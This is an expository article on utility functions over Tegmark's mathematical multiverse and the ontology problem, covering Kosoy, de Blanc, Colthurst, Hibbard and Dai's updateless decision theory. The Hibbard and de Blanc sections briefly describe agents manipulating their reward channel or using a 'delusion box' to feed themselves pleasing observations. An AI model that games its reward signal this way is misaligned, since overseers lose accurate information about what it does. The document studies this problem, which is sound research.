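# Utility functions over the Level IV multiverse and the return of the ontology problem

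## Utility functions, ontologies and the Level IV multiverse

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A multiversal utility function assigns a number to every universe in the Level IV multiverse, or in some workable substitute for it. The Level IV multiverse is the collection of all mathematical structures, each regarded as a universe. It is the highest of the four levels that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Parallel Universes* (2003). Since about 2009, a small number of decision theorists, writing mostly on internet forums, have used it to state goals for agents that do not know what their universe is made of.

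### The glider maximiser

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, that changes in steps. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live cells among its eight neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are the grid's entire physics. They produce gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that reappear every four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

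In a 2015 post, *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy imagined an agent that lives inside a Game of Life and prefers histories with more gliders. As long as the agent is certain that it lives on such a grid, its goal is clear, because one can count the gliders in any history of the grid. But an agent has only finite information about its universe, and its observations might fit a world of particles and fields in which a computer is running a Game of Life just as well as they fit a Game of Life itself.

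The trouble shows up when the agent compares its options. The usual rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible worlds, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

Suppose the agent's utility function counts gliders on a grid. The agent assigns 70% probability to the world being a grid, where some action would yield 100 gliders, and 30% to the world being made of particles. The action's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (its utility in the particle world). The function is defined only on grids, so the expected utility is undefined.

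Filling the gap by giving every particle world a utility of zero, whatever the agent does, is a poor solution. Those worlds then drop out of every comparison between actions, so the agent behaves as though it were certain of the grid. If it then discovered that it lives among particles, all its options would score the same and it would have no reason to choose one over another. Kosoy wanted an agent without this dogmatism, one that would look for appearances of the Game of Life in whatever universe it turned out to inhabit and make gliders there.

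An ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. The glider maximiser's ontology consists of cells, the states live and dead, and time steps. The ontology problem is how to determine what a goal stated in one ontology means in another, such as whether a pattern of charges in a memory chip is a glider. An agent has an ontological crisis when it changes its ontology and finds that its goal is no longer well defined. Kosoy's glider maximiser is a toy example, but she expected human preferences to have a similar form, with people and their emotions in place of gliders.

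One way to avoid the crisis is to choose in advance a utility function that assigns a value to any universe that might turn out to be real. Its domain must then contain universes of every kind, and Tegmark's hierarchy lists those kinds.

### Tegmark's four levels

Tegmark uses "our universe" to mean the region from which light has had time to reach us, a sphere about 4 × 10²⁶ metres in radius. Level I is the rest of the same space. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, every arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, and Tegmark estimates that the nearest exact copy of any reader is about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. The physical laws are the same there as here, and only the starting conditions differ.

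Level II comes from a version of cosmic inflation, the theory that space expanded enormously in its first instants. In this version, the expansion never ends everywhere at once, and bubbles of ordinary space keep forming. These bubbles may differ in their physical constants, particles and even number of dimensions, but the same fundamental equations hold in all of them. Level III consists of the branches of the wavefunction in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Tegmark argues that Level III adds only more copies of the kinds of universe already found at Levels I and II.

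The fundamental equations vary at Level IV. A universe whose basic law is the Game of Life belongs only to this level, since Levels I to III contain at most computers that simulate such a universe.

### From an external reality to a mathematical structure

Tegmark's argument for Level IV in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) starts from the external reality hypothesis, which is that there is a physical reality completely independent of humans. Many physicists accept this premise. A complete description of such a reality has to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it cannot rely on words like "particle" or "observation", whose meaning people supply. Tegmark calls this supplied meaning baggage. A description without baggage can contain only elements, whose names are arbitrary labels, and the relations among them.

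Tegmark defines a mathematical structure as a set of elements with relations. He therefore concludes that the physical world is a mathematical structure. This claim is called the mathematical universe hypothesis.

His simplest example has two elements and one relation, addition modulo two: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0. Rename 0 "even" and 1 "odd", and the same table states how even and odd numbers add. Tegmark counts the two versions as one structure, because the labels mean nothing by themselves. He also has a code that turns any finite structure into a string of digits, and this one becomes 11220000110. The string breaks down as follows:

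- 1, 1, 2: there is one set and one relation, and the set has two elements.
- 2, 0, 0, 0: the relation takes two arguments, both from set number 0, and returns a member of set number 0.
- 0, 1, 1, 0: the entries of the addition table.

The conclusion is stronger than the premise supports. Hamlin (2025), in *The universal theory of structure*, defends the hypothesis but divides it into a weak claim, that mathematics can describe physical reality exactly and completely, and a strong claim, that physical reality is identical to a structure. Hamlin writes that independence from observers gives a reason to believe the weak claim but does not strictly entail it. Physics is full of idealisations, and even the best mathematical description might not fully match the world.

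Tegmark gets from the weak claim to the strong one by relying on the principle that isomorphic structures, those whose elements and relations match one to one, are the same structure. That seems right for structures, but someone who thinks the world is made of stuff that merely has a structure will say that the principle does not apply to the world. Tegmark replies that any such extra stuff would, by definition, have no observable effects. This is a reason to leave it out of physics, but it does not prove that the stuff is absent.

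So far the argument concerns only the structure that is our universe. Tegmark reaches the others through John Wheeler's question of why these equations hold and not others. If only some mathematical structures existed physically, a fundamental division in reality would go unexplained. Tegmark removes this division by supposing that all of them exist physically, a view he calls mathematical democracy. In 2003 he listed this as a separate assumption. By 2007 he held that the mathematical universe hypothesis implies Level IV, since physical existence is then just mathematical existence. One can still accept that our universe is a mathematical structure without accepting that physical and mathematical existence are the same.

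Removing the baggage creates a problem for the glider maximiser, because "glider" is itself baggage. A Level IV universe consists only of elements and relations, with no labels for the gliders, rooms or people in it, so the agent would have to identify them from the relations alone. Physicists face a version of the same task. Tegmark wants to use a structure's equations to derive what an observer inside it perceives. He calls this one of the most important questions in theoretical physics and admits that he has no complete answer.

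### Only computable structures

Mathematicians cannot always determine whether a relation holds. For example, a program can search for two primes above a number *n* that differ by 2 and halt when it finds them, but nobody has proved that it will halt for every *n*. For certain other statements about whole numbers, no program that always halts can determine whether they are true. Tegmark worried that a structure with relations of this sort might not be properly defined.

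Tegmark therefore proposed a narrower view, the computable universe hypothesis, under which the structure that is our physical reality has only relations that a program can work out in a finite number of steps. Every such structure has a finite description, so one could in principle number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is a major restriction, because nearly every successful theory in physics uses real numbers, and a typical real number takes infinitely many bits to write down. Tegmark does not claim to know whether physics can do without them.

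The hypothesis requires a program that computes the relations, but not one that runs the history of the universe forward in time. Tegmark contrasts it with Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that programs themselves correspond to physical realities. Most multiversal utility functions are defined over programs or their outputs, so they are closer to Schmidhuber's proposal than to Tegmark's.

### What exists, and what an agent must consider

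In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, and thinks any science student should too. But he finds the further claim, that the world *is* the structure and that all other mathematical structures also exist, "devoid of content" because its predictions are too weak and any result can be read as support for it. Simple laws would confirm that nature is mathematical, and messy laws would confirm that ours came more or less at random from the structures that permit life.

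Aaronson also asks what fraction of the mathematical multiverse consists of worlds that contain a single cube and nothing else. The answer depends on choices that nobody has an agreed way to make: which programming language to describe the worlds in, whether a cube must have faces or only edges, how to identify a cube in a string of bits, and whether two programs for the same cube count once or twice.

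How much the lack of evidence for Level IV matters depends on how Level IV is used. Tegmark uses it as a claim about what exists. An agent can instead use it as the space of possibilities it has to consider, and Kosoy points out that one may read Tegmark's universes as "potential" ones in which the agent might find itself. An agent that believes exactly one universe exists, without knowing which, still needs a utility for each candidate. It need not believe that mathematical existence is physical existence, so the objection about missing evidence doesn't apply to it.

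To compute an expected utility over the Level IV multiverse, an agent needs a weight for each universe, meaning how much that universe counts in its decisions. Writers disagree about whether this weight is a probability, a degree of existence or a degree of care. The agent also needs a way to recognise a glider in a string of bits, which is no easier than recognising a cube.

### Weighing universes by the length of their programs

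Most of the proposals take their weights from algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information a single object contains. Its basic tool is the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program is a string of bits on the machine's input tape, and its output is another string, which can encode the history of a universe.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Where *T* is the machine and *ℓ(p)* is the length of program *p*, Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it in effect as

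$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : T(p) = x\}$$

A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can print a 1 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

The Solomonoff measure turns complexity into weight. Let fair coin flips fill the input tape of the machine, and ask how likely each output is. A tape begins with one particular program of *n* bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program thus receives 2⁻¹⁰ of all random tapes, or one in 1,024. A 20-bit program receives one in 1,048,576, so the shorter program has 1,024 times the share of the longer. To find the weight of an output, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, add up the shares of all the programs that produce it:

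$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the shares never overlap and their total cannot exceed 1. For endless outputs, such as a universe that runs forever, a similar formula gives the probability that the output begins with a given string.

Choosing programs by coin flips strongly favors simple outputs. A run of one hundred ones would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, if coin flips determined the output directly. If they determine the program instead, and some 30-bit program prints that run, the run's weight is at least 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

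Kosoy offered a picture that joins this machinery to Tegmark's: think of Level IV as a universal Turing machine fed with random bits, whose outputs are the universes. The expected utility of the whole ensemble is then a sum over programs,

$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\, U(T(p))$$

in which *U* is the multiversal utility function. Suppose a 10-bit program writes a universe of utility 1 and a 20-bit program writes a universe of utility 500. The first contributes about 0.00098 to the sum and the second about 0.00048. Even with 500 times the utility, the more complex universe counts for only half as much.

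No program can compute the measure exactly, because that would require knowing which programs halt, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general method can determine this. Programs can only approximate the measure from below. The measure also depends on the choice of machine. Hutter states the standard result that changing the machine shifts every string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Someone predicting a sequence can make up for an unlucky choice of machine with enough data. An agent weighing universes it will never observe has no such data, so Aaronson's question about the programming language matters more here than in forecasting.

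### Logical uncertainty

Each program in the sum is deterministic, so once it is on the tape it has only one possible output. If the agent lives in one of these universes, the program also computes the agent's decision. When the agent wonders what would follow from an action, it is wondering about the result of a computation it has not carried out.

This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. It concerns mathematical facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. For example, a short program determines the digit of pi at decimal place 10¹⁰⁰, and no experiment bears on it. A sensible bettor gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten and revises those odds only after calculating or proving something. But this violates the standard rules of probability, which require probability 1 for whatever follows logically from one's certainties. An ideal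 reasoner who knows the definition of pi therefore already gives the true digit probability 1. The Solomonoff measure does not solve this problem, because it assigns weights to programs as though their outputs were known.

For an agent that considers every program at once, logical uncertainty plays the role that learning from observation plays in ordinary decision theory. Kosoy saw it as a way to estimate hard computations with limited resources, and doubted that any computable quantity could ever properly be called "the probability that this program halts". A commenter objected that an agent sometimes has to act on such a question, for instance when deciding whether to devote resources to searching for a fast algorithm that may not exist. Kosoy answered that the agent needs to know only whether the search would succeed within some finite time, because an algorithm found later would not be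 worth the resources used to find it.

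## Goals defined on physical states, and why they break (2008–2011)

In 2010, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked forum users where he could find the first statement of the ontology problem. Roko Mijic pointed him to *Ontologies, approximations and fundamentalists*, an August 2008 post on Mijic's blog, and added that Peter de Blanc had come to the problem independently.

Mijic argued that because an agent is smaller than the universe it lives in, it has to state its goals in an approximate ontology. When it later finds a more accurate ontology, it has to restate its goals in those terms. If this is right, even a well-designed agent should expect ontological crises as long as it keeps learning.

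Dai replied that a small agent can hold its goals in compressed form, storing a rule without storing everything the rule applies to. For example, a program of a few dozen lines can define the number of gliders in a Game of Life of any size, even though no computer inside that Game of Life could run the program on the whole grid. The agent may lack the computing power to determine which action best satisfies its goal, but that is ordinary logical uncertainty and does not require restating the goal.

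This defeats the argument from size, at least for goals that can be compressed. Mijic accepted that human preferences can be, and probably those of many artificial agents. He replied that the real problem arises when a goal refers to things that belong to a mistaken ontology, such as souls or anticipated future experience. Compression doesn't solve this problem, because a shorter description of the goal would still refer to those things.

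The standard human case is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that made sense only within the old view of life. The example appears in *Ontological Crisis*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place.

Goals about anticipated experience fail in a different way from the soul-counter's goal, which matches nothing in the new ontology. Many ordinary preferences concern "me in the future", and they work because there is normally exactly one such person. If a machine scans a traveller, builds a copy at the destination and destroys the original after a delay, two people fit that description. Another participant in the 2010 exchange pointed out that the traveller may agree to this beforehand, but the original left waiting will then object.

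Mijic expected that there might be a series of such shocks, while Dai expected that one translation might be enough. Either case requires an explanation of how a translation works.

### De Blanc's finite state models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, proposed a procedure motivated by the case of an agent that is taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is about atoms. If the agent's programmers then give it a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all.

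An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal depends only on its own inputs, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the world is made of. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, works this way by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejected this solution because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, whereas a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

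He therefore kept goals about the world but considered only worlds described by finite state models. A finite state model has a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol (an action), the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (an observation). The new state depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the old state and the action. The observation depends only on the current state.

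Tables of probabilities describe such a model completely. Each action *x* has a transition matrix *Tˣ*, in which each column gives the chances of moving from one state to each of the others. Another matrix, *A*, gives the chance of each observation in each state. The agent has an old model, *O*₀, on which its programmers defined its utility function, and a new model, *O*₁, which it now believes. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols, since these belong to the agent's body rather than to its theory.

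De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. Once the agent has the map, the rest is simple. The utility of a new state *j* is the average utility of the old states *i* to which it corresponds:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \varphi_{ij}\, U_0(i)$$

The difficulty is finding φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states, for much the same reason that Tegmark ignores labels. He wanted φ to be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic, and close to one if they are nearly isomorphic. He argued that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

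To make "nearly" precise, he added a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asked how well each model could reproduce the other's predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, we should get something close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold with the models' roles reversed, and translated states should lead to the same observations.

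De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an approximate distribution *Q* matches the true distribution *P* and grows as *Q* gives less probability to what *P* expects:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

For two matrices he adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then chooses the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

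$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

Each observation term in de Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor that would require multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The version here follows his description in words.

### The corridor that turned out longer

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 on the rightmost square and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

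Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allowed that it might conceivably stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it had thought, but any other answer would be strange.

His program started from random maps and repeatedly made small improvements. It stopped at several different local optima, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows that map, and the third column gives the resulting utilities for the agent's actual goal. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not try, in which the agent wants to stand on the third of the four old squares.

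| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method passes the test because the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor. With the other goal, it would head for the fourth square and value the middle square about half as much. That is a reasonable reading of "third of four" in a corridor of five, but "third from the left" is also reasonable and would put the agent on the middle square.

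The maps fit less well than the final utilities suggest. Suppose the agent is on the middle square and moves right. The new model predicts square 4 with certainty. To predict the same move through the old model, the agent translates its position to old square 2 or 3 with about even odds, moves right to old square 3 or 4, and translates back. Old square 4 becomes new square 5. Old square 3 becomes new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.283. Using the old model therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, and puts nearly half the probability on new square 5, the right end.

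De Blanc noted that translating a state from one model to the other and back comes close to leaving it unchanged. This is true of the four-square corridor, where the end squares always return to themselves and the two inner squares do so with a probability of about 0.85. In the five-square corridor, however, the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

The goal survives this blurring because it happens to concern a square with a unique observation. Only one square in each corridor looks like the right end, so any map that keeps the observations consistent has to match those two squares. The method identifies states only by what the agent would see in them and what its actions would do there.

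The goal in Mijic's example of souls has no such anchor. De Blanc did not discuss this case, but his criterion gives an answer for a small version of it. Suppose the old model has two states, a body with a soul and a body without one. They look identical, and no action can turn one into the other. The new model has a single state, a body. If the map sends that state to "with a soul" with probability *p*, the total divergence for each action is −log *p* − log (1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is one half. An agent that values souls at 1 and their absence at 0 therefore values every body at 0.5, whatever it does. Its utility function is well defined again, but it gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

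De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it applies to only one class of ontologies and is computationally intractable for large ones. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different sizes, or when states vary continuously. The last gap is serious for his own motivating case, because the standard quantum description of atoms uses continuous quantities.

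The corridor example is also an easy case of an ontological crisis. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, treats the ontology problem as an umbrella term for many problems of different difficulty. One broad category is changes in granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes the world. Dividing the corridor into five squares instead of four belongs in that category. A blog post titled *Ontological Crises* (2018) makes a related criticism of the whole literature, that writers usually pick examples in which it is moderately obvious how people would want the crisis to end.

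### Objections to the translation

In May 2011, a commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum post that linked to the paper, thought that choosing an ontology and a way to move between ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms was doomed or at least highly premature. De Blanc might have partly agreed, since he wrote that he wanted to open the subject, not close it.

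The other commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric because *D(P‖Q)* and *D(Q‖P)* generally differ. The asymmetry matters less than it seems to, because the formula adds the divergences in both directions, treating each model in turn as the true one. Exchanging the two models and the two maps therefore leaves the total unchanged. But the choice has consequences that de Blanc doesn't discuss. The divergence is infinite whenever the approximation gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the true model. A map that sent each of the four old squares to exactly one new square would leave a new square out. The old model would then give zero probability to the agent arriving there, and the penalty would be infinite. So the criterion forces the blurred map seen above, though a different measure of distance might have allowed a sharp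 one.

In a 2013 comment on the paper, Thomas Colthurst objected to the last step, in which the agent applies its old utility function through the map. Suppose the old ontology has ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of a position is its number. The new ontology has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, and the map drops the last digit. Positions 30 to 39 then all have utility 3, and the utility jumps to 4 at position 40. An agent that wanted to be as far along the line as possible now has no reason to move from 30 to 39. Colthurst thought its utility should rise evenly along the line.

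A reader answered that de Blanc's map is probabilistic and can therefore blend old states smoothly. This is true in the corridor example. If the four old squares have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the map gives the five new squares utilities of 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. The utilities rise with every square, although by uneven amounts. But de Blanc's criterion doesn't require smooth utilities, because it compares only predictions. The smoothness here is a by-product of how the map blends old states.

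Colthurst's remedy was to look for a new utility function directly. The agent starts with a prior over utility functions, meaning a rating of how acceptable each would be before it considers the old goal. It then picks the best-rated function that agrees with the old one on average, so that the new positions corresponding to an old position have the old position's utility as their mean. In the example, a new utility of *x*/10 − 0.45 meets this condition exactly and rises evenly. Colthurst suggested that the prior should favour three properties:

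- Continuity: states that the agent's actions easily turn into one another should have similar utilities.
- Symmetry: if exchanging certain states makes no difference to the way actions work, it should make no difference to the utility.
- Simplicity: a short, fast program should be able to compute the utility.

He called such criteria meta-preferences and admitted that naming them does not explain how to construct them. His example is a robot that is cautious about some resource, so that it prefers a certain gain to an even chance of twice as much. The robot then discovers a second resource that its old ontology did not contain. The old utility function doesn't settle whether the robot should be cautious about that one too, and neither do continuity, symmetry and simplicity. The designers have to supply an answer, and unless they have thought about such cases beforehand, the robot may behave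 unexpectedly.

Colthurst also doubted that the agent needs to construct the map at all, because the evidence for a new theory usually supplies one. Special relativity restricted velocities to those below the speed of light, but it also included rules for adding velocities and for how accelerations produce them. The argument is fair for physics, where a new theory normally has to explain why the old one worked. It does not apply to souls, because the theory that replaces them does not explain what they correspond to.

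A deeper objection is that the crisis may be impossible. In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong listed ways the translation might go wrong. In his example, a Newtonian agent that maximises pleasure over time learns about relativity. It might then accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. A commenter replied that an agent whose prior and utility function use the same ontology can never abandon that ontology. Faced with surprising observations, it will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, model them using the things it already believes in. In both cases, its utility function still applies as before.

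Vanessa Kosoy's glider maximiser is a good test case. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, including a simulation of particles and fields. If the agent were certain that it lived on a grid, it could explain evidence of particle physics by concluding that it was inside a simulation running on a very large grid. Its goal would still be well defined, because it would want gliders on the underlying grid. It would care about a Game of Life running on a computer in its laboratory only for that computer's effect on the underlying grid.

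The commenter acknowledged that the utility function may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended. So an expressive prior does prevent the crisis, but the agent may go on pursuing a clear goal that nobody wanted it to have. De Blanc had suggested a version of the same alternative, in which one might give the agent a single large model, state utilities for only some of the model's states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would never have to change models, but it would still need a rule for generalising.

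### Hibbard's descriptions in search of a match

Bill Hibbard came to the subject from another direction in the same year. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that agents which value only their observations will, given the chance, use a "delusion box", a device that replaces true observations with pleasing ones. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the model's internal states. If *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* the learned model and *z* a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is an average over what may be going on out of sight:

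$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing it as a specification, which the agent later matches to a structure in that model. The specification might be a name and address, a set of images or a mathematical description, as in "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise".

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, and the agent observes only *s* and *v*. Its goal is to set one of its action variables equal to "the environment variable that is not observed". After a training period, the agent's model will very probably contain exactly one such variable, *r*, so the goal refers to *r*. Since *r* always takes the value that *s* had one step earlier, an agent that keeps observing *s* can match *r* every time. But *s* departs from its regular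 pattern at random about one step in a hundred. An agent that used the delusion box to feed itself false observations would lose track of *r* and score worse, so Hibbard's agent does not use it.

Unlike de Blanc's agent, this one has no old model to translate from, so it needs a description that fits exactly one thing in the model it learns. Hibbard noted that his example would fail if the learned model contained no unobserved variable, or several. The agent would then either fail or keep learning in the hope of finding a match. The soul-counter and the traveller with a copy face the same problems. Hibbard thought designers would know enough about the physical world to write specifications that avoid these problems, but he conceded that the approach cannot work in an arbitrary environment.

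Hibbard assumed that matching algorithms exist but did not describe them, so the ontology problem remains unsolved in the matching step. Whether a glider maximiser of this kind would count a pattern of charges in a memory chip as a glider depends entirely on the matching algorithm.

Both methods start from a goal defined in one description of the world and repair it when the agent adopts another. The repair lasts only until the agent's theory changes again. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard had his agent learn a new model periodically, perhaps at every time step, so it might have to match its specifications again each time. De Blanc hoped a programmer could do the work in advance by listing a family of ontologies and translating the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. An agent that came to believe in an ontology outside that family would face the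 crisis again.

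## Preferences over all programs and all mathematics (2009–2010)

Two years before de Blanc's paper, Wei Dai proposed a utility function that no new theory of physics could leave undefined, because the function would cover every universe from the start. The proposal appears as an example in his forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai wrote the post mainly to develop a decision theory that avoided the paradoxical advice existing theories gave in certain puzzles, many of them about agents whose choices someone else can predict. Forum users came to call his theory updateless decision theory, or UDT.

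### Programs that run the agent

Dai considers the choice from the position of the agent's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code *S* and to an input *X*, a string of bits that records all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output string *Y*, which it chooses by evaluating what would follow if *S* returned *Y* on input *X* instead of some other string *Z*.

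The most direct consequence is that every program that calls *S* with input *X* receives *Y*. What the program does next may depend on *Y*, and someone who knows the program can trace how. Dai calls these the computational consequences of the choice.

Logical consequences are broader, because the agent's choice can also affect programs that never call *S*. Such a program might call a differently written routine that always returns the same output as *S*, such as a predictor's model of the agent. Even a routine that returns only the first bit of *S*'s output has a logical link to the choice.

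Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, *P*, that runs *S* somewhere inside it. Goals about the universe then become preferences about *P*'s execution history, the complete record of what the program does when it runs. For Kosoy's glider maximiser, *P* might be the rules of the Game of Life plus a starting pattern in which some region of cells runs *S*. The execution history would contain the state of the grid at every time step.

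Since the agent does not know which program its universe is, it needs preferences about all the candidates. Dai therefore gives *S* a list of programs, ⟨*P*₁, *P*₂, …⟩, and a utility function on vectors ⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, …⟩, where each *E*ᵢ is an execution history of *P*ᵢ. He also assumes a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each vector is for each possible output.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the rule in full. Let *M(X, Y, E)* be the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to the vector *E* if *S* returns *Y* on input *X*. The expected utility of *Y* is then

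$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

and the agent returns the *Y* for which this is highest. Since each program has only one actual history, the probabilities in *M* express logical uncertainty.

### Weights and vectors

If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a simpler form is enough. The agent then needs only a weight *w* for each program and a utility *u* for each history of that program:

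$$U(E_1, E_2, \dots) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(E_i)$$

Dai describes the weights as a probability distribution over the programs, though he and others soon disputed what the weights mean and where they come from.

Suppose there are two programs, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent can return *a* or *b*:

| Output | Utility in program 1 (weight 2/3) | Utility in program 2 (weight 1/3) | Weighted total |
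|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |

The agent returns *a*. If the weights were equal, it would return *b*, by 0.7 to 0.5.

Now suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one of the two programs goes well and 0 otherwise. Making program 2 go well then raises the agent's utility only if program 1 goes badly. A weighted sum cannot express this preference, because in a weighted sum an improvement in program 2 adds the same amount whatever happens in program 1. A utility function on vectors can, because it assigns a number to each combination of outcomes.

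The difference can change the agent's choice. Suppose that if the agent returns *c*, its mathematical intuition gives even odds that both programs go well or that neither does. If it returns *d*, exactly one program will go well, with even odds on which. Each program then has a 0.5 probability of going well under either output, so *c* and *d* score equally under a weighted sum. The agent that wants at least one program to go well gives *d* an expected utility of 1 and *c* only 0.5.

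Dai chose the vector form because it can represent almost any preference, except those about universes that no program can compute. He later admitted to Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, that this generality makes it rather useless for some purposes, such as working out how to merge several people's preferences. Kosoy's sum over programs is a weighted sum, so an agent that follows it cannot have the preference that at least one universe goes well.

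### Deciding without updating

Unlike an agent that follows the usual rules of probability, Dai's agent never sets the probability of a world to zero when its observations rule that world out, and never scales up the probabilities of the others. If it notices that some program never calls *S* with the input it has received and has no logical link to the agent's output, it can safely leave that program out of the calculation, but the list of programs and the utility function stay the same.

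The difference matters in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, on heads, asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it will refuse, because it can no longer receive the $10,000.

Dai models the puzzle as a program with two runs, one for each side of the coin, and gives each run a weight of one half. The agent starts with $100. If it is the kind of agent that pays, and the predictor is perfect, it ends up with nothing in the heads run and $10,100 in the tails run, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. So Dai's agent pays, even after seeing heads. If the predictor is imperfect but is right with the same probability *p* whether the agent pays or refuses, paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.505.

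Despite this, the agent can learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Dai treats every order of the ten balls as a separate run of the program, and the agent looks for the rule for predicting from past draws that has the highest average score over all the runs. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary updating. It scores about −7.98 on every order, while always answering one half would score −10.

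For the same reason, a discovery in physics is only more input to Dai's agent. If the glider maximiser finds evidence that its world is made of particles and fields, its input *X* changes but its programs and utility function stay the same, so its goal cannot become undefined.

In February 2010, Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy. The reason is easiest to see with a program that calls *S* twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2, and goes well only if the two outputs differ. Under the original rule, the agent considers each input separately. On input 1, the best output depends on what *S* will return on input 2, and on input 2 the agent faces the same question in reverse. In the revised version, which McAllister also sets out, the agent compares mappings from all possible inputs to outputs, such as "*a* on 1 and *b* on 2". It finds the mapping with the highest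 expected utility and then looks up its answer:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

This calculation does not depend on any observation, so in principle the agent could finish it before observing anything. Its utility function would have to be complete by then.

### From programs to the Level IV multiverse

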